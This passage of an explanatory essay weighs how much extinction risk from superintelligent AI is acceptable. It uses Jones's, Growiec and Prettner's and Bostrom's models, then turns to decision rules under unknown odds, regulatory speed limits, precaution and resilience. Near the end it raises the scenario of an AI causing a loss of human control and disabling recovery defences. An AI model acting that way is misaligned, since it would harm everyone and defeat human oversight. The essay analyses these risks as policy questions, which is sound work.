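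The 8 percent average is much weaker evidence than ten million simulations might suggest. Jones chose the ranges that every simulation draws from, and he had no data for the range describing how well spending works. Gan's model of pacing depends on the same unknown, the productivity of safety research. Each simulation also finds the best budget for someone who knows the inputs, but a government has to set one budget without knowing them. Jones's practical conclusion is far more modest. He thinks it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, about $100bn a year, which is roughly eight times the example programme's revenue of $12bn in each earning year.

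Growiec and Prettner report larger sums. With η at 1, their planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, in a world where consumption grows by 30 percent a year. That maximum is not a budget, because complete safety isn't available at any price.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption out of his first calculation and counts years of life. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building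 it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends heavily on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 72 percent.

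Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at 97 percent, because society could wait while researchers make the AI safer. Waiting has a cost, since some people die before the launch who would otherwise have lived for centuries. In his simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to a few cases.

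| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when the risk falls very slowly, unless the risk is extreme, and it soon becomes unnecessary when the risk falls very fast. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

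Bostrom then adds discounting, which usually lengthens the wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, a 3 percent discount rate extends the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life afterwards is twice as good, launching at once is best under the same formula. He also allows for people valuing each extra year less the more years they have, which makes them somewhat more cautious. The curvature he uses, 0.26, is mild. Someone with those preferences would accept a coin toss between instant death and about 2.6 times their remaining life, which many people would surely refuse.

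In a fuller model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with safety research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then a year of good progress, then diminishing returns. The best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the developer can test how dangerous the system is, it should base the length of the pause on the results.

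The advice to pause only briefly depends on a death rate that is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, but his formulas use 2.5 percent. Because that rate is constant over a lifetime, it places many deaths from old age in the next few years. If risk falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8 percent lowers the launch threshold from 19 percent to about 6 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent would then justify waiting roughly a decade instead of eight months.

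Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, chips might pile up and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He therefore prefers that a leading developer use its own head start to pause, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

### Future people, and what living people want

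In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's sum includes only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the opposite view, that the enormous number of possible future people matters most. In 2003 he showed that on that view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

Bostrom acknowledges that he limited the analysis to existing people and that it doesn't by itself support any policy. He has told critics that he doesn't endorse the limit as a complete moral view, but thinks it could be one part of a sensible one. He adds that voters and governments give little weight to people who have not yet been conceived. Critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist. Governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, for instance.

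Haggstrom's other complaint is that the sum replaces what living people want with an estimate of their wellbeing. Many of them want humanity to continue after their own deaths. We can add this wish to Bostrom's first calculation by supposing that each person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life:

(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

If F is 40, so that people care about humanity's future as much as their own, the limit only falls from 97 to 94 percent. Even if they care ten times as much, it is still 76 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same two levels of concern lower the limit from 44 percent to 28 and 7 percent respectively. Concern for humanity's future therefore affects the limit most for people who are not strongly attracted to a life of 1,400 years. The calculation assumes that humanity would survive without superintelligence, which Bostrom doubts.

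He thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

Concern for the future can justify taking more risk. In Jones's model, as people discount the future less, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but it rises above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. This is because future people would live longer too and, with births unchanged, more of them would be alive at any time. The result assumes that society must choose between AI now and AI never. If society could have the same medical advances fifty years later with much less danger, a patient planner would wait.

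Distribution also matters, because poor people have more to gain from growth. Under Jones's rule with η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. Bostrom similarly argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

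This argument assumes that the benefits reach those people. If only 1 percent of the population received the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below about 25 percent, even though the other 99 percent would face that risk and get nothing for it. Critics also point out that a powerful AI controlled by a few people could leave everyone else in a condition worse than death. Bostrom's sum leaves out this possibility because it treats death as the worst result.

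Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Of these objections, this one is the hardest to meet by changing a number. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but a developer would be choosing for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Growiec and Prettner raise the related worry that the decision may fall to a few politicians and company heads with unusually low risk aversion.

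Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own work. In his models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Allowing for the common view that extinction is worse would lower all of his limits.

### Which assumption drives each verdict

| Calculation | Verdict | Assumption that matters most | Result if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, AI that society can switch off | Accept 33% in total | Welfare has no ceiling (η = 1) | 4% if η is 2 |
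| Jones, one-off risk for faster growth | Accept 4.9% (η = 2) or 1.9% (η = 3) | AI brings wealth but not longer life | 29% or 26.5% if AI halves the death rate |
| Growiec and Prettner, one-off risk | Accept 0.28% | A year of life is worth 430 years of consumption | About 16% if it is worth six |
| Jones, spending on prevention | 8.1% of GDP on average | Spending lowers the risk substantially | Nothing, if it works poorly |
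| Bostrom, launch now or never | Accept 97% | People live 1,400 years and don't discount | 44% at a 3% discount rate |

A valuer can check some of these assumptions. Surveys and wage data give evidence about η and the value of a life, but not about how people would feel about risks to everyone at once. Nobody can yet measure how much AI would lengthen lives or how well safety spending works. How much future people count is a moral question that better data would not settle.

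None of the acceptable risks in the table applies directly to a single programme, because they all assume that the alternative is a world that never gets the AI. If the example developer stopped, a rival would probably build something similar later. If the developer would bring Jones's 10 percent growth forward by one year, and η is 2, this justifies adding at most 0.19 percentage points to the chance of extinction, or 0.64 points if the AI also halves the death rate. A developer that defends a risk of several percent by citing the benefits of AI for all humanity is counting gains that would mostly have arrived without that developer.

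## Should expected value be used at all when the odds are unknown?

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Bostrom set very different limits on acceptable risk, but they all rely on expected value. Some economists and philosophers object to using it when nobody knows the probabilities. Their alternatives range from planning for the worst case to seeking a plan that does tolerably well whatever the odds are.

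### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

Frank Knight distinguished two kinds of ignorance in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakages as a fixed cost. Knight called this measurable kind "risk". He kept "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that nobody can group them and count the outcomes, and he thought profit was the reward for bearing uncertainty. An AI safety failure fits his description of uncertainty well, but Knight offered no rule for such cases. He observed only that business people make the best estimate they can and then judge how far to trust it.

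Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a test in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

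Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. No single probability of black, b, can explain both choices:

A over B requires 1/3 > b

D over C requires 2/3 > 1 − b, so b > 1/3

These people apparently want to know the odds, and will give up a possible advantage to do so. Their choices break a rule central to Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. A yellow ball loses under both A and B and wins under both C and D, so it shouldn't affect either comparison, and anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself broke the rule when tested.

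Defenders of expected value call the pattern a mistake, perhaps caused by a suspicion that whoever filled the urn is cheating. But some people stick to their choices after hearing this argument. This shows that expected value leaves out something they care about, though it doesn't show that they are right.

### When tiny probabilities take over the sum

A large enough outcome can dominate an expected value however improbable it is. Suppose a critic of the example programme counts the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives at $10m each, or $10²³ in total. A 1 in 10 trillion chance of that loss lowers the programme's expected value by $10bn, more than the $7.5bn it is worth without a safety failure. A supporter could answer that the system has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of preventing an extinction, which adds $10bn. The decision would then depend on which of two unmeasurable numbers was larger, and nothing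 the developer knows about research, sales or accidents would matter. This problem arises even when the average is finite, unlike the one in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. But the result depends on how finely the valuer divides the outcomes. If the programme's hazard of 1 percent a year consisted of 200 separate routes to failure, each with a probability of 0.005 percent, every route would fall below Buffon's threshold and the valuer would ignore the whole hazard.

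The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that anyone who refuses to end up with a minuscule chance of an unimaginably large prize has to turn down at least one exchange that looks attractive. Suppose someone has a guaranteed prize and is repeatedly offered a vastly larger one in return for a slightly lower chance of winning. Each exchange looks attractive, but after enough of them the chance of winning anything is minuscule.

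Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid the problem in practice by limiting whose losses a government counts. They say that one prominent argument from the value of future generations "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They add that a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts the present generation, already supports preventing catastrophes. This approach removes the most extreme stakes from the calculation, but the government still needs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

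### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors made a different objection in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). Some losses are ruinous, meaning nobody can recover from them. If an activity carries even a small, constant chance of ruin, repeating it enough times makes ruin almost certain. A society that always had one AI system running, with a 0.1 percent chance of failure each year, would have a 9.5 percent chance of a failure within a century and 63 percent within a thousand years. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through the whole system. They would still use it for local harm, however serious.

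Expected values can mislead when people repeat a gamble. Suppose a society could take a gamble each year with a 60 percent chance of tripling its wealth and a 40 percent chance of losing everything. After ten years of gambling, its expected wealth would be 357 times what it started with, but the chance that it had any wealth left would be 0.6 percent. A planner who maximised expected wealth would accept the gamble every time.

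Most economists would answer that the planner was maximising the wrong quantity. Maximising expected utility can also mean rejecting the gamble, if extra wealth matters less and less and the sum includes everything that ruin would destroy. Ruin also isn't certain if its annual chance falls fast enough. If the hazard started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every decade, the chance of ever having a failure would be about 2 percent. A rule that forbids any chance of ruin also can't be used to choose between two options that both carry one. A society that gave up AI would still face pandemics and wars, and AI might make some of them more or less likely.

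Deciding which activities could be ruinous is also hard. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. For an AI programme, the argument is a good reason to treat an unrecoverable failure differently from a very expensive one, but a board can't use it to determine whether its own programme could fail unrecoverably.

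### Does every choice imply a probability?

An expected value can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a failure would cost $500bn. Half the board thinks the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, which would make the programme worth +$6.4bn. The other half thinks it is 1 percent, which would make the programme worth −$3.3bn. The average is +$1.6bn, which no board member believes, and a programme that everybody agreed was worth +$1.6bn would have the same expected value. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related complaint about catastrophe figures that seem precise, and recommends examining the pathways to harm and the assumptions behind the mathematics.

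The traditional reply, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to Savage, is that nobody can avoid having odds. If L is $500bn, the programme breaks even at a hazard of about 0.69 percent, so a board acts as if the hazard were lower than that when it funds the programme and higher when it declines. If the board doesn't state its assumption about the hazard, the decision still relies on one, and others will find it harder to question.

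Ramsey and others also argued that betting on inconsistent odds loses money. Someone who gives a 60 percent chance to a failure and a 60 percent chance to no failure should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a failure, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if there isn't. Together the tickets cost $120 and always pay $100, so the buyer loses $20 either way.

Philosophers and statisticians who represent belief by a set of probabilities accept the consistency argument but not the conclusion that each person must have a single number. The board's refusal shows only that it acted as if h were above 0.69 percent, which could mean any value up to 100. A person can also refuse to take either side of a bet. Someone whose evidence allows any chance of failure from 10 to 80 percent might pay no more than $10 for the first ticket and sell it for no less than $80. At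 prices in between, this person doesn't trade, so they can't lose money to a clever trader. Savage's theorem rules this out by assuming that people can rank every pair of options, an assumption these critics dispute.

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, found a difficulty with this position. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a failure happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet has the reverse payoffs. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone who puts the probability of a failure between 10 and 80 percent could reject each bet when it is offered, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, and so miss the guaranteed gain. Defenders can reply that a person should consider both bets together, but a board doesn't always know what it will be offered next.

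The Bayesian reply is convincing on accountability, since a board should be able to say which probabilities would justify its choice. It is less convincing as an argument for a single figure. A board whose evidence allows any hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent can still use a break-even hazard of 0.69 percent, and averaging the range into one number adds no evidence. But a range that includes the break-even hazard does not settle the decision, so the board needs another rule.

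### Maxmin, regret and equal weights

Suppose the board of the example programme agrees only that the hazard is between 0.1 and 1 percent a year and that a failure would cost at least $100bn. It is considering two upper bounds on the loss, $500bn and $1tn. The programme's value falls as either the hazard h or the loss L rises, so it is highest at 0.1 percent and $100bn, and lowest at 1 percent and whichever upper bound the board chooses.

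| Hazard and loss | Value if L is at most $500bn ($bn) | Value if L is at most $1tn ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, $100bn | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| 1%, $100bn | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| 0.1%, upper bound | +6.4 | +5.4 |
| 1%, upper bound | −3.3 | −13.5 |

Declining the programme is worth zero in every case. Three simple rules then give different advice:

- **Equal weights** treats the four cases as equally likely. The average is +$3.8bn with the lower bound and +$1.0bn with the higher one, so the board accepts the programme either way.
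- **Maxmin** chooses the option whose worst case is best. Starting could lose money and declining can't, so the board rejects the programme either way.
- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the best choice for the case that turns out to be true. Declining could forgo $7.3bn. Starting could lose $3.3bn with the lower bound and $13.5bn with the higher one. The board keeps its largest possible regret as small as it can by accepting the programme in the first situation and rejecting it in the second.

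As the upper bound on L rises, the rules switch to rejection at widely different values: $337bn for maxmin, about $695bn for minimax regret and about $1.2tn for equal weights.

Equal weighting still produces an expected value, and what counts as "equal" depends on how the valuer describes the cases. If the board spread its belief evenly over the whole range of losses up to $1tn, the programme would again be worth about +$1.0bn. If it instead gave equal weight to each doubling of the loss, so that a loss between $100bn and $200bn was as likely as one between $500bn and $1tn, the value would rise to +$4.1bn. A board that doesn't know the odds has no reason to prefer either method.

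Maxmin uses no probabilities, but it judges a programme only by its worst case. If the three better cases were each worth $1tn, it would still reject the programme to avoid a possible loss of $3.3bn. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maxmin's recommendations as often too conservative.

Minimax regret takes account of missed gains, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision it leads to. Suppose the upper bound is $500bn and a trader offers the board a contract that pays $6bn if the hazard and the loss are both at their highest and costs $20bn otherwise. The board would never sign it. But with the contract available, the worst case for starting the programme is $9.3bn worse than the best choice. That exceeds the largest regret from declining, $7.3bn, so a board using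 minimax regret would reject the programme.

Policy writers use the idea of regret more loosely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. This advice is often sensible, but it covers only cheap measures, so it doesn't apply to cancelling a programme worth $7.3bn.

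### Less extreme versions of maxmin

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maxmin a more moderate form in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). The decision-maker has a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under every one of them, and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest:

choose the option that maximises the minimum, over all P in the set, of expected utility under P

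This rule explains Ellsberg's choices. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for bet A, zero for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so people who follow it prefer A to B and D to C.

How pessimistic the rule is depends on which probability distributions are in the set. Suppose the board limits the probability of the worst of its four cases and divides the rest equally among the other three. With the $500bn bound, it accepts the programme as long as no distribution in the set gives the worst case a probability above about 65 percent, and with the $1tn bound, the limit falls to about 30 percent. Plain maxmin is the special case in which the set allows the worst case a probability of 100 percent.

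The main objection is that the rule can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose someone prefers bet D, which wins on black or yellow, to bet C, which wins on red or yellow. If they learn before choosing that the ball isn't yellow, the lowest possible chance of winning is now zero for D and 1/3 for C, so they switch to C. Similarly, a developer that followed the rule might approve a programme because of what it planned to do after a test, then do something else when the result arrived. More information could make it worse off by its original standard.

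Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual rule in 2005, which economists call smooth ambiguity aversion. The valuer gives each model of the world a weight, calculates the expected value under each model, and then penalises a wide spread between the results. One convenient version is

Value = −(1 ÷ a) × ln(weighted average of e^(−a × V))

where V is the programme's expected NPV in billions of dollars under each model and a measures dislike of not knowing which model is true. Near a = 0 the rule is an ordinary weighted average. As a grows, it approaches maxmin.

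Someone with a = 0.1 would accept even odds between a model with a gain of $10bn and one with a loss of up to $4.9bn. With equal weights on the four cases, the programme is worth +$2.8bn to this person if the bound is $500bn and −$3.2bn if it is $1tn. At the $1tn bound, the ordinary average is only $1.0bn, so even someone with a mild dislike of ambiguity would reject the programme.

The smooth rule avoids maxmin's reliance on a single case, but it requires more numbers. The board has to weight the models, but it was looking for another rule because it had no good basis for doing so. It also has to choose a, which it can't estimate from accident records. A valuer could try several values of a, but might report only the one that gives the preferred answer.

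### Looking for a plan that survives

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory measures how wrong the best estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Suppose the developer's best guesses are a hazard of 0.1 percent and a loss of $100bn, and it wants an expected NPV of at least zero. If both guesses are too low by the same factor, the programme still breaks even up to a factor of 5.9, which means a hazard of 0.59 percent and a loss of $590bn. If the board requires an expected NPV of at least $3bn, the factor drops to about 4.5. The developer can calculate this factor for several plans and choose the plan with the highest one.

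Info-gap gives a board a clear sense of its margin for error without requiring the probability of an error. But that margin depends on the initial best guesses. If they had been 0.5 percent and $500bn, the factor would have been only 1.18, even though the break-even line would have been in the same place. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and persistent critic of the method, argues that under severe uncertainty the best guess may be nowhere near the truth, so searching around it shows little. He also considers the method a form of maxmin under another name. Info-gap therefore suits a developer whose estimates are rough but based on evidence better than one whose estimates are guesses.

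Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, starts with a plan and tests it in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures without assigning them probabilities. Analysts look for the combinations of conditions in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They consider probability only after this, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another plan to be better. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the approach to several climate-economy models at once, without giving each a probability, and finds that a robust policy cuts emissions faster. Several works on AI policy also draw on this literature, including *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*.

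In the example, the plan fails when the hazard is near 1 percent and the loss is near $1tn. The developer could respond with the moderate safeguards from the earlier comparison, which lower income from $12bn to $11bn a year and cut the hazard to a tenth of its original level.

| Hazard before safeguards, and loss | Original plan ($bn) | With safeguards ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, $100bn | +7.3 | +5.4 |
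| 1%, $100bn | +4.8 | +5.2 |
| 0.1%, $1tn | +5.4 | +5.3 |
| 1%, $1tn | −13.5 | +3.3 |

The version with safeguards is the best choice under equal weights, maxmin and minimax regret, so the board no longer has to settle which rule is right. The revised plan can still fail if the safeguards are less effective than expected. In the worst case, the programme breaks even only if they cut the hazard by a factor of about four. The board can now concentrate on testing the safeguards, which may be easier than agreeing on the hazard.

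The approach has no final decision rule, and sometimes every affordable plan fails in at least one simulated future. Analysts choose the models, ranges and plans, so any route to failure they overlook is missing from every simulation. Reports often give the share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds. Readers may mistake this share for a probability, but adding more high-hazard futures would lower it without any change in the world. Even so, the search for a better plan is valuable, because the other rules only compare plans that somebody has already proposed.

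### A speed limit for a technology

A government faces a further difficulty because the developer usually knows more about its system than the regulator does and bears less of the harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the regulation with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns. They find that it is a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as its own evidence changes. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and is free to act as it chooses.

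A hypothetical case shows how the cap works. At full scale, a system brings society $10bn a year if it is safe and costs society $30bn a year if it is dangerous, and nobody can reverse its release. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 20 percent and will learn in a year whether the system is safe. The regulator values the second year's benefits and costs at 90 percent of the first year's.

Release now: (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) × 1.9 = $3.8bn

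Wait a year, then release only if safe: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = $7.2bn

The regulator therefore sets the cap at zero for the first year. If the firm bears only a third of the harm, it values immediate release at $11.4bn and waiting at $7.2bn, so without a cap it would release at once.

No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator could achieve by steering the technology itself, because in the worst case the firm learns nothing beyond what the regulator knows. The cap always does at least this well. The firm is less cautious than society, so if private information makes even the firm stay below the cap, society would want it to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only policy that both achieves the best guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to revise it later.

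The result needs several assumptions:

- The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and more of it is better in the first case and worse in the second.
- Scaling up is irreversible.
- The regulator and the firm begin with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is never more cautious than society.
- The regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap.

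In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but that the worst case matters here because a firm that sees no disaster will naturally grow more confident. In a hypothetical example, the regulator would stop if the chance of danger was above 25 percent, while the firm would continue up to 50 percent. A firm whose estimate slowly fell from 50 to 30 percent would keep going throughout, although society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that, without a strict limit, it can turn a small difference in caution into very large losses.

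The third assumption is the most serious limitation under deep uncertainty. The guarantee holds whatever the firm knows or wants, but it depends on the regulator's starting probability of danger. If the regulator in the invented case put that probability at 10 percent instead of 20, the same method would recommend immediate release. The theorem therefore supports a particular kind of regulation without showing how strict it should be. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them, and they think the world may still be some distance from needing any.

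### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is a much older, legal answer to unknown odds. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle has since become a general principle of international law, and that it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

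On a weak reading of the precautionary principle, uncertainty doesn't prevent a government from acting, and the principle can help it defend restrictions against trade claims. On a stronger reading, the government must act. The strongest reading reverses the burden of proof, so a developer has to show that its system is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues favour reversing the burden for AI because developers hold most of the relevant information, but they acknowledge that the idea lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

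That version could be very demanding. Proving from experience that the example programme's hazard was below 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years without a failure, so a regulator that required such proof would in effect ban the programme. A regulator that accepted less evidence would have to decide how much was enough, which would again require judging probabilities.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because every course of action carries some risk. A rule that delayed a medical AI, for example, could lead to deaths. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety, provided regulators choose the least costly way to achieve it.

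John McGinnis, a law professor, argued against regulation in *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022). He thinks the risks are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators couldn't tell which research creates them. He argues that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that international rules would fail because nobody could verify what other countries' laboratories were doing. He would subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, partly to learn more about the dangers. Druzin and colleagues quote him contrasting the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus that it poses existential risks.

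McGinnis's practical objections are serious, particularly the one about verification, but his argument is incomplete as cost-benefit analysis because a lack of consensus doesn't make the expected harm small. For the example programme, the benefits outweigh the expected harm only if h × L is below about $3.5bn in each earning year, and he would need a reason to believe that it is. Lawfare makes a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the forecasts. Regulators in other fields have long had to act on risks that nobody could quantify exactly.

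*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a course between a ban and inaction, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building up their ability to respond. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) proposes that rules for new technologies be revised regularly by default. It also proposes that regulators specify extreme outcomes in advance and work through scenarios. These proposals work less well if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself.

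### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into limiting the damage. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on making every model safe or keeping the dangerous ones out of reach. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. RAND (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the disagreement among experts, and defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

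Resilience reduces the loss from a failure, L, rather than the annual hazard, h, which makes it attractive when h is unknown. Suppose a failure of the example programme would cost $1tn, and better backups, faster security repairs and emergency planning could halve that. The expected saving is $1.0bn in today's money if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and $10.2bn if it is 1 percent. A government that could buy this protection for less than $1bn should do so at either hazard. These defences would also reduce the damage from other developers' systems and from attackers who don't use AI.

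AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also argues that precautionary restrictions on AI would have to grow steadily more intrusive, perhaps extending to what researchers may publish. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can at least control enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. The essay still allows for precaution, but it calls for a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated, when the burden falls on people who didn't cause it, or when a less restrictive measure would work.

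The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and other harms that society can recover from. It is much weaker for a loss of human control, because the system might disable the defences, and no recovery plan helps after extinction. A few months' delay may also be worth more than the essay allows if defenders use the time well.

A developer that can lose only its assets gains nothing from halving a $1tn loss, so governments would have to provide most of the money to reduce such losses. AI as Normal Technology concedes that they have so far been reluctant to spend it.
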